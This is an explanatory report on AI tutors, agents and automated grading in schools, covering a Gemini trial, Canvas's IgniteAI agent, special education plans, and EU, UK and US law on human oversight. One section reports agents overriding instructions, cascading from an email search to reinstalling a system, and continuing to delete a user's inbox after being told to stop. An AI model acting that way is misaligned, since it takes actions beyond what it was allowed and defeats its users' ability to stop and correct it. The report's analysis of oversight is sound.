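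It would have been almost impossible for a teacher to approve each of Gemini's replies before students saw it. The average Gemini class had about 36 students, or 18 pairs, and the average conversation had 15 messages, about half of them from Gemini. With one conversation per pair, Gemini would have sent nearly 140 replies in a 45-minute lesson, so the teacher would have had to approve one every 20 seconds and do nothing else.

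After about eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others on an outside company's maths test (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488). That is equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. This estimate adjusts for students' starting scores. Without the adjustment, it was 0.216 and could have been due to chance.

This is the best evidence here that an AI tutor can help students without anyone approving its messages. It doesn't show that supervision is unnecessary, because every class that used Gemini had structured lessons in which teachers planned and led the work. Google and Fab AI call the teachers' contributions essential.

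Conversations in which students mainly wanted solutions from Gemini made up 25% of the messages in the first week, but 5% over the whole trial. Gemini gave direct solutions in 2.1% of its messages. Another Gemini model sorted the conversations into these categories, so one Google product was used to assess another. Still, the contrast with GPT Base in Turkey is large. The locked setting probably contributed, and the teacher walking past may have too.

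The gain varied widely between students. The estimated benefit was 0.445 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average in maths, but only 0.055 for one who started the same distance below. Grade 8 classes with Gemini gained about 0.35, while grade 7 classes with it did slightly worse than those without, by 0.078. Only 16 classes were in grade 7, so that figure is uncertain. A school that adopted Gemini because of the average result could widen the gap between its stronger and weaker students.

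Supervision may be part of the reason. One teacher described students calling for help "from all angles" during Gemini lessons and thought many struggled to read the messages. The trial's data don't support reading difficulty as the explanation, because students with weak reading scores gained about as much as the others. The stronger student in each pair may also have done most of the thinking. Nine teachers said they had paired stronger students with weaker ones. They had instructions to swap the students' roles each lesson so that both got a turn at typing. The researchers couldn't match the conversations to individual students' results to see who had learned from them.

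## AI agents that act inside school software

AI agents that can make changes in a course are now available in the software where schools keep deadlines, assignments and marks. The chat tutors in the last section could write to students but couldn't make such changes. This section's main example is the IgniteAI Agent for Canvas, a learning platform made by the US company Instructure. Administrators in the United States and Latin America got the agent in January 2026 and instructors got it a few weeks later, but students can't use it.

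### What the Canvas agent can read and change

Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas* describes an agent that works through more than 500 Canvas APIs, which let one program read or change what another stores. In the company's spring 2026 *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, an employee who also teaches calculus asks the agent which students scored under 70% on an assignment. The agent lists them, writes an easier version of the assignment and gives it only to those students. It then drafts a message telling them they have a chance to improve their grades, and each student receives it as a message from the teacher.

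The agent can also create pages, change due dates and sort students into groups. It can read every course that the teacher can, including those from past years, but it doesn't remember earlier conversations.

Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do* lists two limits that matter for high-stakes decisions. The agent won't modify grades in the Gradebook, where Canvas keeps marks, and it won't do anything that the user isn't authorised to do. Teachers are authorised to change grades, so Instructure must enforce the first limit by some means other than user permissions. The list doesn't specify whether the agent lacks a tool for changing grades or has one but is instructed not to use it.

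The agent can also affect grades despite the limit on changing them. Suppose the mark on the demonstration's easier assignment replaces the original one. A student who scored 69% could end up with 85%, while one who scored 71% keeps 71%, all without the agent editing the Gradebook. A person made the decision, since the teacher chose the 70% cutoff, but the agent applies it so quickly that she may never look at the students just above it.

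### Approval and records

Instructure's agent needs the user's approval before it acts, according to *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-23* (2026). It shows a draft of the action and where it will take place, with buttons to approve or reject it. If the action would overwrite existing content, the user has to confirm that separately. After an approved action, the agent shows a summary of what it did.

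Canvas saves conversations with the agent, and an Instructure product manager thought it kept them for about two years. The agent doesn't label its output as AI-generated, because institutions disagree about whether it should. Some institutions add a standard footer or tell the agent to include a note. Instructure (2025) announced that from January 2026 Canvas would reject any request that didn't identify the software sending it, partly to improve audit trails. This helps an administrator trace which program changed a deadline, but it doesn't show whether the teacher read the draft before approving it.

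Nearly all of this information comes from the company that sells the agent. On EdTech's *Instructure Releases the IgniteAI Agent*, an independent analysis, credits the company with releasing a product it first demonstrated in July 2025. A demonstration shows what an agent can do but not how often it goes wrong. The presenter compared the agent to an enthusiastic teaching assistant and admitted that "every now and then, it decides to go a little crazy".

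### How colleges limit it

Access to the agent is off by default, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-01-17* (2026). An administrator has to turn it on and can limit it to particular departments or courses. Instructors can opt out, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent now available for instructors in the U.S. and Latin America*.

Colleges have made different choices about who can use the agent and where. Ithaca College in New York was withholding it from instructors while its technology staff studied it, according to the college's *Canvas' IgniteAI Features and Nutrition Facts*. Xavier University's *Canvas IgniteAI* directs staff to a separate test copy of Canvas that students can't enter and that resets every week. A bad change there can't reach students, but the agent can still read any student records in the copy. Teachers also have to move anything useful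 into the real course themselves.

Cost limits some colleges' access to the agent. After the free period ended, the agent became part of a paid tier called Canvas Next. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Canvas IgniteAI* explains that Stevens chose the Core tier instead.

Another company, EAB, sells agents that students use themselves, including one in its Navigate360 software that generates course plans and answers questions about them at any hour. EAB's *Navigate360 AI FAQ for Partners* (2025) says that a college can switch each agent on or off and controls the information available to it. This limit is narrower than the one in Canvas, where the agent can see whatever its user can. But a course plan may have higher stakes than a deadline. If the college forgets to add a new prerequisite to the agent's information, a student may discover a year later that she can't take the course she planned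 for.

### How often teachers hand over grading

Canvas has a separate grading tool in SpeedGrader, the screen where teachers mark work. It suggests a score and feedback for a written assignment, based on the teacher's marking criteria. The tool isn't an agent, and teachers are supposed to use their own judgement. Ithaca College tells staff that students get a notice if their instructor used it. So a student learns that AI suggested her mark, but may not learn whether AI wrote the message about it.

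The best-known data on delegated grading comes from *Anthropic Education Report: How educators use Claude* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed about 74,000 anonymised conversations that appeared to come from people working in higher education. Grading was much less common than preparing teaching materials, but in 48.9% of grading conversations, the educator mostly had Claude do the task instead of working on it together. Anthropic also surveyed 22 Northeastern University faculty members, who rated grading as the task at which AI was least effective.

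The study counted conversations, so it doesn't show that Claude set half of the marks. A professor who asked for a mark may have read the essay and ignored Claude's answer, and a few users could account for many of the conversations. Claude had no access to professors' gradebooks in an ordinary chat, so somebody still had to enter each mark. An agent that could enter marks would remove the last step at which the professor had to look at them.

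Teachers may learn less about their students' work even if the software marks it correctly. Burley warns that those who routinely delegate feedback miss chances to engage closely with that work. A history teacher who reads 30 essays may notice that half the class has confused two treaties, and change the next lesson. She could ask the software for a list of common mistakes, but without reading the essays she would find it harder to tell whether the list was any good.

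### Why a missing permission is stronger than an instruction

A school can limit what an agent does by withholding permissions. Within the permissions the agent has, a teacher can set its goal and boundaries, such as extending a deadline by at most one week. The software can hold consequential actions until the teacher approves them. Afterwards, the school can use records to find out what happened and, if the action can be reversed, repair some of the damage.

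Permissions come first because, like the fences in the first section, they work whatever the model does. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* (April 2026) argues that a long series of actions can weaken an instruction, or that the agent may override it to solve a problem along the way. In its example, an agent that can't find an old email rewrites its search program, installs a missing component, causes a conflict and ends up reinstalling the whole system. Each step makes some sense as a response to the one before. The article also cites a security researcher at Meta who reported that an agent had started deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

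These examples are an argument and an anecdote, so a school can't use them to estimate how often its own agent would do such things. But even rare failures matter when an agent is widely used. If an agent broke a rule against changing marks in one task out of 10,000, a district that gave it 200,000 tasks a year could expect about 20 unauthorised changes. If the software blocked the agent from changing marks, those 20 attempts would fail.

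United Nations University prefers software that blocks risky actions rather than a prompt that tells the agent to ask first, because an agent that fails to recognize a risky action won't ask about it.

It also recommends starting with the fewest permissions the task needs. The Canvas agent starts with the user's permissions, except for actions Instructure has ruled out. This is convenient, but a teacher who wants to move one deadline doesn't need an agent that can read all her old courses. Administrators have much wider access than teachers, and Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes 2026-03-02* (2026) describe how an administrator can post an announcement to several courses with one prompt. A wrong date in that announcement would reach every student in those courses.

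Permissions are crude, though, because a school that removes the agent's access to due dates also loses its help with the hundreds of harmless changes that teachers make each term. Written instructions are still useful for guiding choices the agent is allowed to make, such as how formal a message should be.

### One agent and three requests

Suppose Ruth's history teacher, Mr Bell, has an agent that can do more than the one in Canvas. He asks it to extend her essay deadline, then to enter her final mark, and finally to refer her for misconduct because he suspects that a chatbot wrote the essay. The school could set these limits:

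| Limit | Extend the deadline | Enter the final mark | Refer for misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Due dates in this course | Draft marks only | No access to the referral form |
| Boundary | At most seven days | Only marks that Mr Bell has already decided | Collects the essay and its submission times if he asks |
| Approval | One click, with the old and new dates | Mr Bell publishes the mark himself | Mr Bell writes and sends the referral |
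| Record | Both dates, who asked and who approved | Every version of the mark | The referral and all the evidence, open to Ruth |
| Reversal | Restore the old date before Ruth sees the new one | Correct the mark and tell anyone who received it | Withdraw the referral and tell everyone who saw it |

The deadline is easy to restore in the database, but students may already have planned around the new one. If Ruth spent the weekend on her maths because her essay was now due on Monday, restoring Friday's deadline would make the essay late. The agent should therefore be able to extend a deadline with little fuss, while shortening one needs more care. A single permission to "change due dates" covers both, so the school would need a rule inside the tool to distinguish them.

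Deciding a mark is a separate task from entering it. If Mr Bell has 30 marks on paper, an agent may well copy them into the gradebook more accurately than he would at ten in the evening. Instructure's ban on changing grades rules out this clerical help as well as the dangerous use, in which the agent decides the marks. Letting agents enter draft marks would allow the clerical help without that danger, provided that Mr Bell checks the drafts against his list before he publishes them. He can correct a mark after publication, but the correction may not reach a parent who has seen the wrong mark or a college that has received it.

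The decision to refer Ruth should stay with Mr Bell, even though a referral isn't a finding of misconduct. A referral tells other people that he suspects her, and they may remember this after he withdraws it. The school would have to block the agent from using the referral form and also restrict whom it can message, because otherwise it could email the head of year. The evidence the agent collects could also be biased. If it's told to find signs of cheating, it might include that Ruth submitted the essay at 2 a.m. and leave out the three drafts she saved that week.

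### Special education plans

In special education, the person who clicks "approve" may have no right to decide alone. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act requires US public schools to give each child who qualifies for special education an individualised education programme, or IEP. The IEP describes how the child is doing, sets goals for the year and lists the teaching and adjustments the school will provide. The team that writes it includes the child's parents, teachers, someone from the school district and someone who can explain the child's test results. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the programme must aim at progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances.

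Many teachers already use AI for these plans, mostly to draft text. In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, 57% of special education teachers said they had used it in the previous school year for an IEP or the simpler plan that some other disabled students get, up from 39% a year earlier. The share who had used AI to write a whole plan rose from 8% to 15%.

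Individualized education programs (IEPs) take a lot of time to write, and some evidence suggests that AI improves the writing. Rakap and Balikci (2024), in *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism*, found that special education teachers wrote higher-quality goals with ChatGPT than without it. But the study was small and measured the quality of the written goals, so it can't show that the children learned more.

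A well-written goal can be wrong for the child. Daniel, an invented nine-year-old with a reading disability, reads aloud quickly but can't say afterwards what the passage was about. A chatbot given his age, his diagnosis and a test score might suggest that he read 90 words a minute with 95% accuracy by May. That goal is clear, easy to measure and suitable for many children with his diagnosis, but it doesn't address his trouble with comprehension. His mother knows that he follows a story much better if someone stops after each page to talk about it, but the chatbot's draft won't include this unless somebody puts it in the prompt.

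A school could check for generic plans by removing the names from a few and asking staff who know the children to match each plan to a child. If nobody can tell Daniel's plan from those of four other children with the same diagnosis, the plan needs more work. The same check would be useful for plans that teachers wrote without AI, since people also copy goals from old plans and goal banks.

The team can start from a draft, but the parents have to be able to change it. In *Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education* (2004), a federal appeals court found that a Tennessee district had broken the law by effectively settling a boy's programme before the meeting. Parents who first see a ten-page AI draft at the meeting may think the decisions have been made, even though a draft doesn't settle the programme. The teacher could use AI to help put her notes and two or three possible goals in plain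 language, then send them to the parents a week before the meeting.

Once the team has agreed on a plan, an agent could be more useful in carrying it out. Suppose Daniel's plan gives him 50% more time on every quiz, but his teachers forget the extra time on four of the 40 quizzes they set each year. An agent that added the time automatically would protect him better than one that had to wait for approval, which someone could also forget to give. The agent would still need to notify the teacher of each change and let the teacher correct it.

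The same agent could also change Daniel's education without anyone deciding to. If it gives an easier assignment to everyone under 70%, as in the Canvas demonstration, he may get one nearly every week. His teacher has a good reason to approve each one, but by the end of the year he has taken an easier course than his classmates, and his team never discussed it. To prevent this, the school could have the software count the easier assignments and alert the team after, say, the third in a month.

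### Teacher control and the cost of approval

*Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, by researchers at two universities in Kyoto, proposes three ways to give teachers control over agents that work with students. First, the agent should pause and call the teacher when, for example, a student keeps repeating the same misconception, gets very frustrated or raises something sensitive. Second, teachers should be able to change the agent's goals, tools and autonomy during a lesson. Third, they should be able to interrupt the agent and change what it was about to do.

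The paper doesn't test these proposals, and the first could overwhelm a teacher. If the agent calls her once every 20 minutes for each of 30 students, she will get a call every 40 seconds. She could raise the threshold for calls, but then she would miss some students who needed her. Under the second proposal, the school needs to set an upper limit on the agent's autonomy, because a teacher who can reduce it in a difficult lesson can also increase it when she is busy.

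Being able to stop an agent is less useful if the user can't undo what it has already done. Instructure warns that the Canvas agent can't continue a task if the user leaves the page. A teacher who closes the page while the agent is halfway through moving eleven deadlines could be left with some old dates and some new ones. A good interface would list the finished steps and offer to reverse them.

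The main objection to approving every action is that it uses up the time the agent was meant to save. In the Canvas demonstration, the agent turns a chapter with eleven sections into a module with an assignment for each section. It asks for 23 approvals: one to create the module, eleven to create the assignments and eleven to move them into the module. The presenter called this "a lot of babysitting". Instructure is working on a way to approve such a plan all at once.

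Whether that helps depends on what takes the time. For $n$ assignments, the minutes saved are

$$S = n(m - r) - kc - w$$

where $m$ is the time to create one by hand, $r$ is the time to read the agent's version, $k$ is the number of approvals, $c$ is the time per click and $w$ is the time to write the prompt. Suppose an assignment takes four minutes by hand, the prompt takes two minutes and each click takes five seconds. If the teacher doesn't read the eleven assignments at all, she saves about 40 minutes. If she reads each for two minutes, she saves about 18. If she needs four minutes for each, she loses about four minutes overall.

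Replacing 23 clicks with one saves less than two minutes in every case. If approving in bulk saves teachers much more than that, they are probably also reading less.

Bulk approval is much safer when all the changes are alike and easy to check. Instructure is building a form that helps teachers write prompts, and its examples include shifting assignments "forward seven days" and pushing due dates "back one week". Both apparently mean a later date, but some people would take "forward" to mean earlier. A list of 40 old and new dates would show the teacher which way they had moved, and she could approve them together after looking for any that fell in the holidays. She would have to read 40 different messages to parents one by one, because each could contain its own mistake.

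## Legal limits on automated decisions about students

In most of the cases so far, a school, college or software company chose how much the software could decide, but European law removes some of that choice. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of many systems that mark, place or admit students. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts significant decisions that software makes from personal data without human involvement. Both laws depend on human reviewers, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

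### The four high-risk uses in education

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. For schools, what matters is the purpose the maker intends a system for. Point 3 of Annex III, a list attached to the Act, names four purposes in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
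- assessing the level of education that a person should receive or can enter
- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

Schools may still use such systems. The Act does ban software that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk when a human reviews its output, because the review doesn't change what the system is for. Software that proposes final marks is high-risk whether a teacher approves all of them or none. Otherwise a company could avoid the duties that apply to high-risk systems by adding an approval button.

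The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers only AI systems, and the Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that just follow rules written by people. The Act might therefore not cover a formula like the one Ofqual used in 2020 to set most A-level grades in England. The GDPR applies to personal data however simple the calculation is.

### The exceptions and the rule on profiling

A system with one of the four purposes can still avoid the high-risk label if it does only minor work. Article 6(3) has four exceptions, and the Commission gives an example from education for each:

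| Exception | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Averaging a year's grades with set weights |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording |
| Detecting patterns or deviations in past human decisions | Flagging an unusual run of grades for a person to investigate |
| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing and translating application files |

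An exempt system must not evaluate the student. Software may sort applications by the school year applied for, but if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it is making a judgement that could affect the decision. Summaries of application files, like those at Syracuse University, are harder to classify because the Commission accepts extracting and organising data as preparation, but choosing what to leave out of a summary is partly a judgement about what matters.

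No exception applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as ability, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting which students will pass maths is profiling, but sorting them by age isn't necessarily. The Commission expects that education systems on the list will often profile students. It even counts software that assigns children to schools by home address, catchment area and siblings as profiling, though this barely evaluates the children.

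A program that profiles students doesn't qualify for the exceptions, but it can still fall outside the high-risk rules if its purpose isn't one of the four listed.

The company that makes the system decides for itself whether an exception applies. Article 6, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, requires the company to document its reasons before selling the system and to show them to national authorities on request. The company must also register the system in an EU database. The law firm Steptoe notes that the EU's 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but simplified the information companies must provide.

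Companies can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts. The Commission assesses linked components together when their joint output materially influences a decision, and it explicitly applies this to AI agents. Suppose Mr Bell's agent, from the last section, used one tool to sort essays, another to score them and a third to enter the marks. The sorting tool might be exempt if he bought it separately, but it would be high-risk as part of the agent.

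### An essay marker, a tutor and a checker of marks

Small changes in use can change how the law treats a system. These classifications follow the Commission's draft:

| System | Probably high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Essay marker | Proposes a mark that counts towards a final grade | Comments on a practice essay |
| Tutor | Decides whether a student moves to a higher-level course | Chooses the next exercise |
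| Checker of human marks | Marks the scripts itself and suggests new marks | Flags a teacher's unusual marks for a person to investigate |

The essay marker is the easiest of the three to classify, but a school can change its classification by using the results differently. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a web page of examples, describes a learning assistant that supports students during the year and reports on them after each unit. The assistant is high-risk because teachers also use its reports to decide end-of-year grades.

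The law is less clear about general chatbots, whose makers may not intend them for marking. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article in a legal directory, explains that a line in the terms of use ruling out high-risk uses won't protect a company whose marketing promotes them. A university that adopts an ordinary chatbot to mark final essays may take on the maker's duties under Article 25, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. Many professors who grade with a chatbot already have it do most of the grading, so some universities could take on these duties without noticing.

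The tutor is the most debatable case. The Commission's draft puts adaptive programs and tutoring systems outside the high-risk category because they support learning and generally don't make final decisions. But Annex III includes evaluations that steer a student's learning. The draft lists recommending remedial modules as one use of such evaluations, but limits the category to assessments that feed into a final decision. It also treats choosing a student's next course or training module as a decision about the level of education. A tutor that chooses Ruth's next exercise is probably outside the high-risk category, but one that decides whether she may start the next unit is a borderline case.

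This leaves out the slow harm from the first section, in which many slightly cautious choices keep Ruth away from harder material. None of those choices sets a grade or places her in a course. Some exclusion is reasonable, because otherwise a spelling app used in class could carry the same duties as admissions software. But a better test might be whether the tutor can keep material from a student for weeks without a teacher's agreement.

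In the EU, a program that checks human marks avoids being classed as high-risk only if people have finished marking and properly review anything it flags. It may flag that a teacher who usually gives high marks for an assignment has suddenly given a group of students low ones. It must not work out its own criteria from past marks and propose new marks. Ofqual allows exam boards to have AI mark the same script as a person and to investigate large differences. The EU would probably class this check as high-risk, because the program evaluates the student's work even if its mark never counts.

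The checker might also profile the teachers. In the Commission's recruitment example, a tool that looks for unusual hiring decisions loses its exception because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Yet the Commission exempts a tool that tracks each instructor's marking over time. This may be because the tool examines only the instructor's marks, but marks are also evidence of performance at work. A cautious school would have the tool flag groups of marks without keeping a record of each teacher. If the head used the results in annual appraisals, the tool could also fall under the Act's separate list for employment.

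The draft treats tools for detecting misconduct unevenly. Software that watches students during an online exam is high-risk, but software that checks homework for plagiarism isn't, because it doesn't monitor a test. A program that flags Ruth's essay as written by a chatbot would presumably not be high-risk either, although the accusation could do her just as much harm. The draft exempts a tool that helps an exam supervisor confirm a suspicion of cheating, because it supposedly improves work a human has already finished. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, since the supervisor is still deciding whether to act and the tool assesses the student's behaviour.

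### What human oversight requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the risks and the setting, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
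- stop the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a school that uses a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The school must also tell students when it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them. A student harmed by such a decision may have a right to an explanation of the system's role in it.

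The duty on automation bias is weak if a company can meet it with a warning on the screen. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Hiding the software's mark until teachers have entered their own would probably reduce the bias more than a warning would.

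The power to override a decision also does little good if people don't dare to use it. Suppose a college lets advisers change a placement chosen by software, but they must write a page of reasons each time, while accepting the placement takes one click. The advisers have formal authority but a strong incentive not to use it. Borchers and colleagues make a related distinction between whether a human is in the loop and who has the authority to decide.

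A teacher may see that one essay deserves a higher mark and override the program, but only someone who sees the whole year's results can notice that it has begun to mark every school's letters and diaries too low. That person needs the authority to stop the marking and a plan for what happens next. If the school has already published half the marks, stopping leaves some students with suspect marks and others with none. It would be safer to hold back all the marks until the checks were complete.

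### The timetable after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in education were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect the Act's ban on inferring emotions in education, which has applied since February 2025.

According to Legal 500, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market or in use by the new date only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private university could therefore keep using a 2027 marking program for years without the new duties, but a public university using the same program would probably have to comply by August 2030. The rule may also discourage companies from improving an old program, because a significant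 design change would bring it under the Act.

The Commission's guidance on classification isn't final. The Act required the guidance by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to the e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act*, and Legal 500 wrote on 20 November that the final version had still not appeared. The final version won't be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though it expects national regulators to follow the guidelines.

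Technical standards are late too. If a company follows an official EU standard, regulators presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of that update, they had published one standard, on how companies manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

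### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities give university admission as an example of a significant decision. Choosing one maths exercise for a student is very unlikely to qualify.

Exceptions exist for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A school would have trouble relying on consent, because a student who has to agree to get a place isn't agreeing freely.

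A person's involvement doesn't change a system's purpose under the AI Act, but it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. This gives institutions a reason to point to any human contribution they can find. In August 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported Ofqual's position that its grading model involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. Teachers had ranked the students, but nobody looked at Hannah's work after the formula changed her A* to an A.

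The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it her poor credit score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding on the contract. Otherwise the borrower could be left without legal protection, since SCHUFA would deny having made a decision and the lender might not know how the score was calculated. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan.

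Suppose a European university buys a score from a company that predicts each applicant's chance of finishing a degree. An admissions officer signs every rejection, but the university turns down nearly everyone who scores below 40. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score itself could count as the decision, even with the officer's signature. The judgment is much less likely to cover a dropout score that a counsellor weighs alongside a talk with the student, especially if the only result is an offer of help.

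How often staff follow a score doesn't show whether they rely on it, because a good officer and a good score will often agree. If officers reject 95% of low-scoring applicants when they see the score and 70% of similar applicants when they don't, the score is changing many of their decisions. If both figures are 95%, it may be changing very few.

SCHUFA calculated its scores on its own account and supplied them to lenders. A company that marks essays for a school usually acts on the school's instructions, so the school would remain responsible for the decision and couldn't refer students to the company for an answer.

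### Norway and the International Baccalaureate

The best-known education case under the GDPR concerned grades awarded by the International Baccalaureate Organization, which is based in Geneva. After cancelling its May 2020 exams, it calculated grades from students' coursework, their teachers' predictions and data about their schools, including earlier results. Norway applies the GDPR although it isn't in the EU, and its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, investigated on behalf of students there.

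In August 2020 Datatilsynet announced that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades. It objected mainly that the grades were unfair and inaccurate, because a grade should describe a student's own achievement and these depended partly on how earlier students at the school had done. Hannah could have objected to her A-level chemistry grade for the same reason.

Fairness and accuracy are general duties under Article 5 of the GDPR, and they apply whether or not a person took part in the decision. An organisation therefore can't answer a complaint that a grade is unfair or inaccurate by showing that someone approved it. The complaint also doesn't depend on the average error across all grades.

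The case is a weaker precedent than SCHUFA, which was a court judgment. Datatilsynet had only given notice of an order it intended to make, and the organisation could still respond. Later that month, after complaints in many countries, the organisation revised its results and promised that nobody's grade would go down.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in February 2026. An organisation can now make significant decisions automatically without fitting one of the old exceptions, as long as it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest it.

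Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Software that places disabled students would often need such data, so a UK school would have less freedom to automate those placements than to automate sorting students by their maths results.

Under the new rule, a UK university could let software reject applicants and offer a human review afterwards. Before, the university usually had to involve a person in the decision or justify not doing so. Now applicants have to object to get a human review, and some with good grounds won't. Exam boards still have to follow Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker.

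The UK Act improves the definition of a solely automated decision by describing it as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Organisations must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. So a person's signature alone isn't enough to count as meaningful involvement, although ministers can make regulations about what does.

### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover admission to academic or vocational programmes, credentials such as diplomas, and suspension and expulsion. Students get notice and a right to information about how the system works. They can opt out unless the business offers a human appeal or meets another exception.

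California's rules are unusually clear about what counts as human involvement in a decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who approves a list of names without opening the files would fail this test.

But these rules won't help most students, because they apply to larger for-profit businesses. They don't cover public schools and universities, or most non-profit private colleges. A commercial training college might have to let applicants opt out of the same software that a state university could use without offering a choice.

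Colorado's 2024 AI law covered decisions that significantly affect enrolment or educational opportunity. It required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assessments of the system's impact, and an appeal with human review where feasible. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 and were still reworking it that year, so a Colorado college should check the current text rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 version.

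### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, the University of Michigan researcher cited in the first section, studied 41 policies for his 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that people be able to overrule the software, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green objects to all three approaches because reviewers follow bad advice and overrule good advice, yet their presence makes a faulty system look safe. An agency can then adopt software it would otherwise have to reject, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

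In some cases in education, requiring human approval can lead a college to buy a model it would otherwise reject. A college might refuse to let a placement model that is wrong about one student in five make decisions alone, but accept it if an adviser has to approve them. If the advisers catch few of the errors, students are worse off than if the law had allowed only full automation or none.

One reply is that oversight is often poor because it is under-resourced. Kandikatla and Radeljić want overseers to have rigorous training, regular reviews and real authority to challenge the software. But a school can provide all of these and still not know whether its overseers catch errors, so it needs to test them.

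Suppose the software is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The reviewer corrects a share $s$ of those errors, but also turns a share $f$ of the correct decisions into wrong ones. The share of wrong decisions after review is

$$e_{\text{after}} = e\,(1-s) + (1-e)\,f$$

Two advisers each review 1,000 placements, of which the software got 100 wrong:

| | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Overrides | Wrong after review |
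|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 40 | 45 | 85 | 105 |
| Second adviser | 70 | 18 | 88 | 48 |

The first adviser leaves slightly more wrong placements than the software did alone, while the second reduces the number by more than half. Both advisers override the software almost equally often, so a college that kept only a log of overrides as evidence that its staff were using their judgement would think them equally good.

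A school can directly measure how often teachers catch wrong machine marks on essays. It takes essays whose marks senior examiners have agreed, gives some a wrong machine mark and others the correct one, and mixes them into the teachers' normal work without identifying them. Including correct marks lets the school count how many the teachers wrongly change. If teachers catch 35 of 50 wrong marks, the true rate is probably between 56% and 81%, a wide range but narrow enough to distinguish useful oversight from approving marks without checking them. The school has to remove the test essays before their marks reach any student's record.

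Testing is harder for placements and dropout warnings because nobody knows the right answer when the reviewer decides. Testing these would take a randomised trial, like the one in New York, and such trials are slower and need many more students.

Green could accept most of this reply, since he doesn't propose leaving algorithms unsupervised. He wants an agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight, and then get public approval, all before using it. The disagreement is mainly about what to do when that evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use, while most current laws would let a school start using it with a trained reviewer and find out later whether the oversight works.

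Testing also can't fix a bad goal, such as the steady pass rate that faculty wanted at the New York colleges. People could question that goal in Green's public review, but an adviser checking one file at a time couldn't.

### What the laws accept as proof

The AI Act mainly requires evidence about design and preparation. A company must document its oversight measures and test its system against performance metrics it chose beforehand. For education systems, the company checks its own compliance. Many public institutions must also assess how the system will affect people's rights before using it. None of these duties specifies how many of the system's errors teachers must catch.

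The GDPR requires an organisation to show that it follows the rules. European data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK and Californian definitions include much the same requirements. A school could show most of this with a job description, a training certificate and a record of who opened which file, but those records would look the same for both of the two advisers.

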